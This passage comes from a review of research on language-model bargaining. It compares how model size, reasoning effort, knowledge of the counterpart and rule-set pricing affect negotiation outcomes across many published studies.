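The evidence on treaties is less settled. Zhang and colleagues report that treaty bargaining remained more stable than the other two games when players differed in capability. But in the thesis, signs of exploitation were strongest in item allocation and in "diplomatic accords", which appears to be the treaty game under another name. The thesis reports less exploitation in the project-funding game because players struggled to coordinate when money was scarce. Its early experiments with more than two players suggest that a capable model can keep its advantage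 in a group, and sometimes increase it, as players settle on obvious compromises or form coalitions.

### One family at six sizes

Parameter count is easier to isolate, because some developers release the same model in several sizes. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment, each size bought from and sold to every other size. In the other, each played both roles against DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. In both experiments, larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller discounts as sellers.

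This comparison is close to the ideal test of whether skill rises with scale, and it is the most direct evidence that parameter count matters. The largest of the six models has 64 times as many parameters as the smallest, but all six are small by the standards of leading models.

The products were cars, electronic devices and real estate. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The score was the price reduction rate, which is the discount as a percentage of the retail price. Zhu and colleagues give exact discounts for two Qwen sizes in a separate comparison limited to 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The dollar columns apply those discounts to a car with a retail price of $20,000.

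| Buyer | Seller | Discount | On a $20,000 car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | $628 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | $1,016 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $1,222 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 11.27% | $2,254 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 13.09% | $2,618 |

Doubling the parameters improved the buyer's result by nearly $400 and the seller's by about $360. The 14-billion-parameter model did about $200 worse than DeepSeek-R1 as a buyer, but over $1,000 worse as a seller.

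Zhu and colleagues say the weaker sellers earn 7% to 14% less, but those figures are for the price received, not the profit. Suppose an item has a retail price of $100 and costs the seller $70. GPT-3.5, the weakest seller in this comparison, gave DeepSeek-R1 a 17.35% discount, so it would sell the item for $82.65. DeepSeek-R1 would sell it to a copy of itself for $93.89. GPT-3.5's price is 12% lower than DeepSeek-R1's, which makes its profit 47% lower.

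Larger models do better partly because they follow instructions more reliably. In the main tournament of nine models, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the buyer's budget at a rate of 11.8% and sold below cost at a rate of 7.9%, compared with 4.8% and 2.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model. Avoiding these errors saves money even when a model's bargaining strategy is no better.

The ranking in the main tournament also depends heavily on the measure. OpenAI's o3 got the largest discounts as a buyer and held prices best as a seller, with GPT-4.1 and o4-mini close behind. But o3 closed fewer deals than GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1 earned the most total profit as a seller, 13.3 times as much as GPT-3.5. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, however, o3 had the highest deal rate in both roles.

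The two deal rates measure different things, though. Zhu and colleagues gave buyers five budgets, ranging from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, any deal within budget loses the seller money, so a seller should have a low deal rate there. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model sold below cost in nearly 18.5% of low-budget negotiations, which raised its deal rate. At the other budgets, o3's low deal rate is a weakness. Zhu and colleagues also had a GPT-4o judge decide from the conversation whether the two sides had agreed, whereas Bergemann and colleagues' models accepted offers with a formal command.

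Average discounts also varied with the buyer's budget, with a gap of almost nine percentage points between the budgets that produced the largest and smallest discounts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that buyers with more money bargain less hard. That is probably part of the explanation, since many weaker buyers revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the retail price. But a buyer whose budget is halfway between cost and retail must get a discount of at least half the seller's markup to make a valid deal. A low budget would therefore produce larger average discounts even if every buyer bargained equally hard.

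### Three families in a freight market

De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also studied size, using three model families at three sizes each. Their results show how averaging over families can mislead. The table gives the average result per negotiation in dollars. A shipper's result is its profit, and a carrier's is how far its price was above or below the route's reference price.

| Family and role | 1 to 1.5 billion | 7 to 8 billion | 70 to 72 billion |
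| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, shipper | 3 | 549 | 1,264 |
| Qwen2.5, shipper | 463 | 407 | 909 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillations, shipper | 380 | 585 | 4 |
| Llama, carrier | −18 | −113 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5, carrier | −64 | −136 | −21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillations, carrier | −65 | −88 | −0.4 |

Averaged across model families, shippers' profits rise with model size, from $282 to $512 to $721. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues warn that scale alone doesn't explain the rise, because two models with 70 billion parameters differ by about $1,260. They are right that the average describes neither model, but the largest DeepSeek distillation failed because it was too slow and ran out of time on nearly every call. Without the DeepSeek family, the averages rise more steeply, from $233 to $478 to $1,087. The largest Llama and Qwen models were also the best of their families in both roles. The Llama models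 come from three different releases, so their differences aren't purely due to size.

Carriers did worst at the middle model size in every family. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute this to forfeits. A model that fails to produce a legal offer scores zero, which is better than a negative result, and the smallest models secured fewer matches than the middle ones. Dividing each average by the share of negotiations in which the model secured a match removes these zeros. This lowers the smallest models' average from −$49 to −$66, but the middle models still average −$113, so forfeits explain only about a quarter of the gap. The rest could be a real disadvantage of the middle size, or the smallest models might have forfeited mostly in negotiations that would have gone badly.

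### Studies that find no steady trend

*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) concluded that model size and bargaining performance were not consistently related. The study tested five models as buyers in nine market settings, including monopolies, sellers with a bad reputation, and markets where either side could lie. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 1.38 on the study's score, compared with 1.04 for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. OpenAI's three models were almost level, with 1.26 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1.25 for GPT-4o and 1.24 for GPT-4o mini.

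Neither company publishes the sizes of these models, so this comparison is really between product tiers and generations. The score also hides some of the differences in bargaining. It adds up three parts:

- the buyer's surplus share, with a weight of 1.01
- how far the buyer brought the price down from the seller's opening demand towards the seller's cost, with a weight of 0.88
- how closely the item bought matches the item wanted, with a weight of 1.10

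The maximum score is 3, and a failed negotiation scores zero. Oh and colleagues chose the weights to fit people's judgments of which of two negotiations was better for the buyer. In a market with only one product, however, the item always matches, so every deal earns 1.10 points, even if the buyer pays the most it can afford.

A buyer who agrees easily can therefore score well. Subtracting those automatic points leaves the part of the score that depends on price. These are averages over the five one-product markets, calculated from Oh and colleagues' results:

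| Buyer | Full score | Deal rate | Price part only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.35 | 76% | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 1.27 | 84% | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.25 | 87% | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.14 | 73% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.93 | 63% | 0.23 |

When the models are ranked on price alone, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the OpenAI models, drops from second among them to last, because its full score came largely from closing deals. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remain nearly equal, so there is still no strong trend among OpenAI's models, but the evidence against a trend is weaker on price than on full scores.

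A smaller experiment by Oh and colleagues measured prices directly. When a seller opened at $550 for a camera, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $445 on average, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro paid $470, and Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $481. Oh and colleagues report that buyers did better when they made the first offer, which was true of 1.5 Pro ($423) and 1.0 Pro ($435) but not of Flash ($486). Making the first offer helped the stronger models and slightly hurt the weakest, so its value may depend on the model's ability.

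*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of this work, keeps the old scores but drops the discussion of size from the main text. It adds newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss in two published sizes, 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Against the same DeepSeek-V3.2 seller, the two scored almost the same when only one product was for sale, with 1.33 for the smaller and 1.32 for the larger. With several products to choose from, the larger scored 1.27 and the smaller 0.99, mainly because the smaller closed only 65% of its deals, compared with 86% for the larger.

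The extra parameters thus seem to have helped with keeping track of several products but not with haggling over one. Both models activate only a fraction of their parameters for each token, about 5 billion in the larger and just under 4 billion in the smaller, so they differ less in active parameters than in total size. When Oh and colleagues gave both models the scoring formula as guidance, the smaller one almost caught up in negotiations over several products.

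Among the other new buyers, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash scored around 1.9, well ahead of both gpt-oss models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.46 on single products, below DeepSeek-V3.2 at 1.68, although both are capable general models. Across companies, capability separates the strongest group from the weakest but doesn't reliably predict how the models in between rank.

In 2024, Xia, He and colleagues had already reported in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* that buying was much harder for models than selling, and that making a model larger did not effectively improve it as a buyer. Their models are now several generations old, and Zhu and colleagues' tournament suggests why a study of buyers might miss an effect of size. Changing the buyer moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller moved it by up to 14.9 points when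 GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Oh and colleagues scored only buyers, so they may have tested for an effect of size in the role where it is smallest.

Parameter count is also a poor guide when comparing models from different generations. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain game, at least one side agreed to lose money in 20.0% of deals between copies of Qwen2.5-14B. The rate was 5.4% for the newer Qwen3-14B, which has the same number of parameters. Moving up to Qwen3-32B reduced it by another 3.7 points, so the change of generation helped more than doubling the size did. Liang and Xu's tiers are also a poor guide when comparing models from different companies. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they class as a baseline model, realised 98.7% of the possible profit, the same as Alibaba's flagship and slightly more than OpenAI's.

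### Whether more reasoning helps

Reasoning budget should be the easiest kind of scale to test, because it can be changed without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues found that larger budgets did not reliably improve bargaining. Other researchers have found benefits, but mostly in avoiding mistakes, saving time or cooperating, and less clearly in taking a larger share.

In Liang and Xu's study, the two older models that don't reason before answering agreed to loss-making deals 36.2% and 20.0% of the time, compared with 2.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model that does reason. The older models' age may explain part of the difference, but a model that works through the sums before answering would plausibly accept fewer bad deals.

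Once a model can do those sums, further reasoning seems to add less. When GPT-5.2 bargained with itself, raising its reasoning effort barely changed the total profit and mainly saved time. After the penalty for delay, the two sides kept 78.5% of the possible value at high effort and 70.7% at low effort. Most of that gain came between low and medium effort.

Oh and colleagues' newer results come closer to showing the effect of more reasoning by the buyer, because the buyers all faced the same DeepSeek-V3.2 seller. Switching on reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 1.85 to 2.00 on single products and from 1.95 to 2.06 on several products, which are modest gains on a three-point scale. DeepSeek-V3.2 did not improve as a buyer. Its score fell from 1.68 to 1.65 on single products and stayed at 1.63 on several.

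Hakimov and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning in *The Price of Thought* (2025). Models played three dialogue games against copies of themselves, in three languages. Reasoning improved GPT-5's performance by 31.4% but raised its cost by nearly 400%. They attribute the improvement to better collaboration and handling of complex tasks. This is compatible with the weak results elsewhere, because a game that rewards two copies for working together measures something different from bargaining over a single price. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile for a buyer may depend on the price of the item.

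The DeepSeek distillation was also slower than Llama 3.3, a model of the same size. In the freight market, it averaged about 92 seconds per decision, just over the time limit, while Llama 3.3 took about 30. Asking the distillation not to reason didn't reliably change its speed. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues ran both models on a single graphics card without enough memory to hold them, so better hardware might have changed the result.

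### How a narrow range hides a trend

Even if capability affects bargaining equally in every study, a study of similar models will find a weaker relationship than a study of very different ones. This effect, called range restriction, can be large.

If the correlation between general capability and bargaining skill across all available models were 0.7, capability would account for 0.7², or 49%, of the variance in skill. The other 51% would come from everything else, such as how accommodating each company has trained its models to be.

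Now take only leading models, and suppose their capabilities are a third as spread out. Variance goes with the square of the spread, so the part due to capability falls to 0.49/9, or about 0.054. The part due to everything else stays at 0.51. The total is 0.564, of which capability accounts for 9.6%, and the correlation is the square root of that:

√(0.054/0.564) ≈ 0.31

An extra unit of capability still adds as much bargaining skill as before, but capability varies less, so other differences between models account for more of the variation in bargaining skill.

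If two models are one standard deviation apart in capability, the more capable one would be the better bargainer about 76% of the time. If they are a third of that distance apart, the figure would be about 59%, only slightly better than chance. Small samples make the relationship even harder to detect. If the two traits follow a normal distribution, a tournament of five models from the narrow group would show no relationship or a negative one about 27% of the time, even though the true relationship is positive. With five models from the full range, this would happen only about 6% of the time.

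Bergemann and colleagues based their conclusion about scale on five models, all near the front of the field in 2025. Ríos and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini got very different results despite similar benchmark scores. Such gaps need an explanation, but we would expect them even if capability were the largest single influence on bargaining across the whole field. Zhu and colleagues' six Qwen models covered a much wider range and showed a clear trend.

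This arithmetic shows that the two kinds of result are compatible, but it can't show that a trend exists among leading models, because the correlation of 0.7 is assumed. Comparing a wide range of models can also exaggerate how much capability matters for practical choices, because the weakest models can barely follow the rules. If most of the trend comes from small models selling below cost or forgetting their budget, it may flatten among models that don't make those mistakes. A company choosing between two leading models would then learn more from how each one bargains than from which is more capable.

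## What models do turn by turn

To find where a bargainer went wrong, researchers look at each offer in order, along with the private reasoning that some models write before making an offer. The final price alone doesn't show whether a seller who got a poor deal misjudged the buyer, or judged the buyer correctly and then conceded too much.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether knowing the other side's priorities helps a model negotiate. Two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date, trade-in value, interior and warranty. In each trial, the researchers randomly set how much each side cared about each term. An informed agent received a list that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible, along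 with advice on using it, such as never conceding something the other side wanted without getting something in return.

There were 100 trials in each condition. A score of 0 is the worst deal a side could accept, and 1 is its ideal.

| Who was informed | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Total | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
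| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing only the seller helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss of 0.044 is less than twice its standard error, so it might be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016. It is safer to conclude that the information didn't help the seller than that it hurt the seller.

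These averages appear to leave out failed negotiations. If a failure counts as zero, the Qwen buyer scores about 0.56 whether or not the seller is informed, and the informed seller's score drops from 0.39 to 0.31. But the failure rate is noisy. In the same uninformed set-up, 13% of negotiations failed in the first experiment and 5% in the second.

The informed agents took in the information they were given. Another model read their reasoning and checked each belief about the other side against the true preferences. Informed buyers' accuracy passed 0.7 by the middle of the negotiation. In one trial, the buyer noted before any offer that the seller wanted a higher price, preferred a sedan and liked annual servicing, which were the seller's three highest priorities. But this was an easy test, because the answers were in the prompt. Uninformed agents also beat chance, which is better evidence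 that models can work out preferences from a conversation.

### Paid and unpaid concessions

Suppose the seller has offered the bicycle for $80 without delivery and knows that the buyer wants it delivered. As before, delivery costs the seller $5 and is worth $20 to the buyer. The table compares three possible next offers with the current one.

| Seller's next offer | Change for seller | Change for buyer | Total |
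| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80 with delivery | −$5 | +$20 | +$15 |
| $90 with delivery | +$5 | +$10 | +$15 |
| $75 without delivery | −$5 | +$5 | $0 |

Both offers use the seller's knowledge to create $15 of value, but the seller gets some of that value only in the second, by asking for something in return for the concession. The car negotiations often resembled the first offer. Information raised the total score, but the side that had it didn't reliably get the increase.

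Cosentino and colleagues calculated two numbers for each revised offer. The first adds up every movement in a direction that the agent believed the other side wanted. The second, own gain, is the average movement in the agent's favour on the terms most important to it. Both should be positive when an agent gets something in return for a concession. On turns with a concession, own gain was usually near zero or negative. In the trials where only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

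The measure probably exaggerates the problem. It counts a simple price cut, like the third offer in the table, as an unreciprocated concession, yet haggling is impossible without price cuts. It also ignores anything the other side gives in a later turn. If the seller adds delivery at $80 and the buyer replies by offering $90, the delivery still counts as unreciprocated.

The final deals are better evidence, because they include any later payment. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers didn't make up for this on price, as the average differed by less than $1,000 depending on which side had conceded the model or interior.

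DeepSeek-R1's sellers also conceded without getting much back. Its buyers tended to grant what they thought the seller wanted, while Qwen's buyers tended to hold it back. When only the seller was informed, DeepSeek buyers made small gains on their own priorities as they conceded.

The researchers then required both agents to write a plan before each offer, naming something to concede and something to demand in return. This didn't bring informed agents closer to an efficient deal, meaning one that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. Their average distance from the nearest efficient deal was 0.053 without the plan and 0.058 with it. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a concession on the down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but the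 seller's would have cancelled the increase the buyer had just asked for.

In 123 sedan sales, the final price was strongly related to the first price anyone proposed and only weakly related to how much each side cared about price. In an efficient deal, a buyer who cares a lot about price would pay less and give up something else. The relationship between opening and final prices is only a correlation, because nobody assigned the opening prices. The prompt may also have influenced the opening prices, since its example offer was a truck at about $35,000, exactly halfway between the seller's lowest permitted price and the buyer's highest.

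Some apparent anchoring may instead reflect what the negotiator making the first offer knows about the deal. In the supply-chain game, Liang and Xu found that opening payments predicted final payments strongly when the buyer went first, but less strongly when the seller did. Only buyers knew the level of demand, and they opened differently when it was high. Their opening offers therefore reflected the value of the deal, which would affect the final payment even without anchoring. If openings do anchor the final terms, negotiators should benefit from opening with a complete set of terms, which some sellers later learned to do through training.

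### A counterpart with known rules

When two language models bargain, either could cause a bad result. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) replaces one of them with a program. For each negotiation, the program draws a reservation price, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed formulas then set the probability that it accepts an offer or walks away, and the size of its concessions. GPT-5.2 puts the program's decisions into words but cannot change them.

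Thirteen models each played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no zone of possible agreement. In each round, the model reported its beliefs about the program's limit, urgency and stance. The table covers eight of the models and a simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining room with each offer. Surplus shares count failed negotiations as zero, and a belief error of zero is perfect.

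| Bargainer | Surplus share | Deal rate | Belief error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 69.4% | 99.3% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 (Z.AI) | 68.6% | 95.1% | 0.218 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 64.0% | 99.8% | 0.260 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 60.6% | 99.2% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 60.1% | 99.1% | 0.212 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 53.1% | 99.4% | 0.242 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 52.2% | 99.9% | 0.247 |
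| Simple program | 38.7% | 99.9% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 18.9% | 52.2% | 0.251 |

Accurate beliefs didn't guarantee a large share of the surplus. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models but ranked ninth by surplus share. The rank correlation between accuracy and surplus share, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.36.

Capability and size don't explain the ranking among the stronger models either. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, beat GPT-5.5. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 took 66.0%, less than Opus 4.6, although GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.4. The models differed most visibly in how long they negotiated. When selling and making the first offer, Doubao finished in 2.1 rounds on average and took 55% of the surplus in completed deals. Opus 4.6 averaged 4.4 rounds and GLM-5.1 averaged 5.0, and both took at least 75%. They did well by holding firm, whereas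 o3 had won its tournament as a seller with a very high opening offer and fast concessions. Each model's style stayed much the same against all six kinds of counterpart.

Because the program's rules are known, Zhang and colleagues could calculate a near-optimal strategy against it and investigate why models fell short. They first gave the model the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the program's hidden traits. Any improvement meant the model had been drawing poor inferences. They then revealed the true traits, and any further improvement showed how much uncertainty had hurt the model's performance. The remaining gap was a failure of control, meaning that the model knew the facts but didn't act on them well.

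Control failure accounted for 98% of GPT-4o-mini's gap. The model walked away from nearly half of the negotiations where a deal was possible, and revealing the program's limit hardly helped. For Claude Opus 4.7, the exact probabilities closed only 1% of the gap, but the true traits closed more than the rest. Grok 4.20 also had almost no control failure. Opus 4.6 was in between, and control failure made up 29% of its gap.

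So at least two strong models could use what they knew. This seems to conflict with the car experiment, but the tasks are quite different. A seller who knows the most a buyer will pay can keep asking for a price close to it, while a seller who knows a buyer's priorities across ten terms still has to devise a trade and get the buyer to accept it. The near-optimal strategy also has to infer the program's traits, so a model that already knows them should find that strategy easier to match. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that leading models closed only a limited part of the gap even with hidden information exposed.

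All 13 models, strong and weak, earned less when the counterpart's messages honestly reflected its stance than when a counterpart following the same pricing rules sent noncommittal messages. The loss was 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 7.2 for GPT-5.5. Zhang and colleagues think that models concede too much to a friendly counterpart and respond badly to pressure. The loss shrank for all eleven models that the researchers also tested on real Amazon products and prices, perhaps because they had a known reference price to go by.

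### Comparing concessions with people's

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared four models with people negotiating over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, and both knew the asking price was $240,000. The human negotiations came from an earlier experiment, and each model played 100 games against itself.

The researchers fitted a curve to each side's offers:

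y = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

Here x is the turn and y is the offer. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The curve can therefore describe someone who holds firm, concedes quickly and holds firm again. The offers centre on d and stay within b of it. The parameter a sets how sudden the change is, and c sets when it happens.

The steep part lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. The Concession-Rigidity Index is the fraction of the negotiation outside it, or 1 − 1.32/(|a|T) for a negotiation of T turns. Over six turns, a = 1 gives an index of 0.78, which means the concessions come in one short burst. With a = 0.25, the index is 0.12, which means the concessions are gradual throughout.

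Human buyers scored 0.64 and human sellers 0.72. The models' sellers scored similarly, from 0.56 to 0.74, but their buyers scored between 0.008 and 0.39. Shah and colleagues read the lowest score, from GPT-4.1-mini, as a sign of too much compliance. However, a buyer who never moves also produces a flat curve with a very small a, so a completely firm buyer can score as completely flexible. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers may have been firm in this way, because their offers centred on $225,000 and their median purchase price was also $225,000, the best possible result for a buyer. Also, a typical negotiation lasted only five or six turns, and a curve with four adjustable numbers can fit almost any sequence that short.

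People typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, o4-mini at $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500. In another experiment, Shah and colleagues changed each side's time pressure and alternatives. With details of the house included, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios, and GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whether the seller was strong or weak. These models seem to have ignored their bargaining position, although a buyer that held to $225,000 was partly following instructions, because the published prompts gave both strong and weak buyers that target price.

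Shah and colleagues also conclude that models' ability to negotiate "does not improve with better models". Their experiment can't support this because it tested only four small OpenAI models and didn't compare any of them with a full-sized version. GPT-4.1-nano is smaller than GPT-4.1-mini and settled closer to the human midpoint, but an even split isn't a measure of skill.

Of the four models, o4-mini did well against other models in Zhu and colleagues' tournament, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in the one run by Ríos and colleagues. The opponents were different, so these results don't establish a ranking, but they suggest that self-play hid differences in skill.

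### Taking the first proposal

A buyer can also lose money by accepting too soon. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market where AI assistants ordered from restaurants and hired contractors for customers. An assistant could contact several businesses and compare their proposals. Every model strongly preferred the first proposal it received. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose it in some conditions. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

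When the researchers varied the order of identical businesses in a list of search results, leading models chose each position about equally often, while the small Qwen3-4B picked the third business 57% of the time for restaurants and 67% for contractors. Greater capability seems to remove position bias in lists, but not the preference for an early proposal.

Taking the first proposal hurts the customer only if a better one arrives later. Bansal and colleagues suggest that this preference for the first proposal helps explain why customers did worse when searches returned more businesses, though they didn't test it separately from other causes.

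Early responses also predict how well a model resists persuasion. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), one model holds a sum of money that another tries to talk it into giving away. Across fifteen holders, those that refused more often on the first turn gave away less, with a correlation of −0.73. When a holder's first concession was $5 or less, it went on to give up everything in only 4% of games. Delaying the first concession didn't help by itself. Holders that first conceded on a later turn lost slightly more on average than those that conceded immediately.

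### Whether better models close the gap

Recognising a tactic seems to help a little. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, the odds that a model conceded on a given turn were about a third lower when its reasoning named the persuasion attempt. The correlation is within each model's own games, so it doesn't arise because some models are both more alert and more stubborn than others. But a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what determines its next offer, as are the beliefs in the car experiment.

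The gap between knowing and acting supports the view that bargaining depends on strategy, because two models with the same information can use it very differently. It is less clear whether the gap shrinks as models improve. Cosentino and colleagues tested two large models from 2025 and no smaller or newer versions of them, so their results can't show a trend. *TERMS-Bench* covers a wider range of ability, but its evidence is mixed. Failures of control dominated in GPT-4o-mini and nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7, but GPT-5.5 lost more from informative messages than GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o-mini was also the only clearly weak model tested, which isn't enough to establish how the gap changes with capability.

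## Bargainers whose offers are set by a program

If a model can read its opponent but still makes poor offers, a researcher can have a short program set every price and have the model write only the sentence around it. This is the most direct way to separate strategy from language ability, because a strong model and a weak one can then make the same offers.

The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2018 to 2024 and are now outdated, since their models are several generations old. People still cite them to argue that bargaining skill can't depend on scale if a one-line rule can beat a large model.

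### Separating the price from the sentence

In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (2018), He, Chen and colleagues split a bargaining program into three parts. A parser reduces each incoming message to a move, such as "propose $150". A manager chooses the next move. A generator then finds a suitable sentence in a database of human negotiations and fills in the price.

The manager learned from 6,682 human negotiations over Craigslist items. In one version, it chose the type of move by imitating people, but a handwritten rule set the price halfway between the two sides' latest proposals. If a buyer bid $150 for a television and the seller countered with $245, the next bid would be $197.50.

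People recruited online then bargained with each version. A score of 1 means a deal at the bargainer's own target price, 0 means the midpoint between the two targets, and −1 means the other side's target. The last column is calculated from the other two and counts each failed negotiation as −1, as He and colleagues did in training.

| Bargainer | Score per deal | Deal rate | Score with failures |
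| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | −0.07 | 91% | −0.15 |
| Network that writes word by word | −0.32 | 75% | −0.49 |
| Network that chooses moves | 0.06 | 84% | −0.11 |
| Learned moves, prices set by rule | 0.23 | 75% | −0.08 |
| Network that chooses moves, trained for the best price | 1.00 | 22% | −0.56 |

The last bargainer had practised against a simulated partner that usually gave in after a few turns, so it learned to name its price and never change it. Real people got annoyed and left. If a failure counted as 0 instead of −1, this bargainer would rank first, but that scoring would treat a lost sale as equal to a deal at the midpoint.

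### One price rule for seven language models

Xia, He and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs*, applied the same idea to large language models. They had noticed that models buying Amazon products opened far too high, typically at 81% to 100% of their budget. Llama-2-70B, for example, had $31.99 to spend on a memory card. It opened at $30 and paid $34.50.

Their method, OG-Narrator, takes the price out of the model's control. On turn t of at most T turns, a buyer with budget B bids

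p = (0.5 + 0.5 × t/T) × B.

If the seller is already asking p or less, the buyer accepts. Otherwise it bids p, and the model writes a message to go with the bid. Here is how the rule would buy the bicycle from earlier, with a budget of $100, T set to 5 and a seller who comes down fairly quickly:

| Turn | Seller's current price | Rule's price | Buyer's move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | $50 | Bids $50 |
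| 1 | $110 | $60 | Bids $60 |
| 2 | $95 | $70 | Bids $70 |
| 3 | $78 | $80 | Accepts $78 |

The buyer gets 55% of the surplus without using any information about the bicycle or the seller's limit.

Xia and colleagues tested the rule with seven models on 930 products, always against GPT-3.5 as the seller. The next table covers the products for which a worthwhile deal was possible. Profit is the average per valid negotiation, calculated from their totals, with failures counted as zero. A profit of 1 equals the whole zone of possible agreement.

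| Model writing the messages | Deal rate alone | Deal rate with rule | Profit alone | Profit with rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 14% | 88% | −0.01 | 2.21 |
| Yi-6B | 27% | 83% | −0.22 | 1.96 |
| Yi-34B | 34% | 90% | −0.15 | 1.76 |
| Llama-2-70B | 47% | 86% | −0.54 | 1.69 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 31% | 78% | −0.49 | 1.47 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 32% | 76% | −0.13 | 1.16 |
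| Qwen-7B | 62% | 83% | −1.13 | 1.04 |

With the rule, every model went from a loss to a large profit. Even GPT-4, the best buyer without the rule, had made a small loss. Phi-2, a small model for writing code with no training as a chat assistant, completed only 47 of the 930 negotiations in the required format on its own. With the rule, it completed 890 and earned more than any other model.

### Where the profit came from

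A buyer can take more than the whole zone only if the seller sells at a loss, which GPT-3.5 often did. For a typical product listed at $100, the buyer's budget is $80 and the seller's cost is about $51, so the rule's opening offer is $40. A seller who accepts it loses $11, and the buyer's profit is 40/29, or 1.38 times the zone. If the cost were $76, the zone would be only $4 wide, and the same purchase would earn the buyer 10 times the zone. A few products with narrow zones can therefore account for much of the total.

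GPT-3.5 also sold when it should have refused. On products with no zone of possible agreement, the rule raised the deal rate from about a third or less to between 66% and 88%. GPT-3.5 was the weakest seller in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, so these profits reflect the seller's weakness at least as much as the rule.

The rule opened low, could never exceed the budget, always produced a valid offer, and kept the model in the right role. Without the rule, Qwen-7B took the seller's role instead of the buyer's in 99% of its negotiations, so its poor result came mostly from confusion rather than bad strategy. Xia and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so the low opening may explain only part of the improvement.

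Wording may still have affected profits in this experiment. All seven models used the same rule against the same seller, yet the most profitable one earned twice as much as the least profitable. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest model came first and the 70-billion-parameter model came fourth. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) gives more direct evidence that wording matters. It used the same Amazon products, with Gemini 2.5 Flash on both sides, and trained a model to rewrite the buyer's messages so that the seller would lower its price or accept. The rewritten messages turned likely losses into gains.

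Developers still separate price from wording. In *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026), a program computes every number and a language model, if there is one, only writes the text.

### Learning to bargain from eBay

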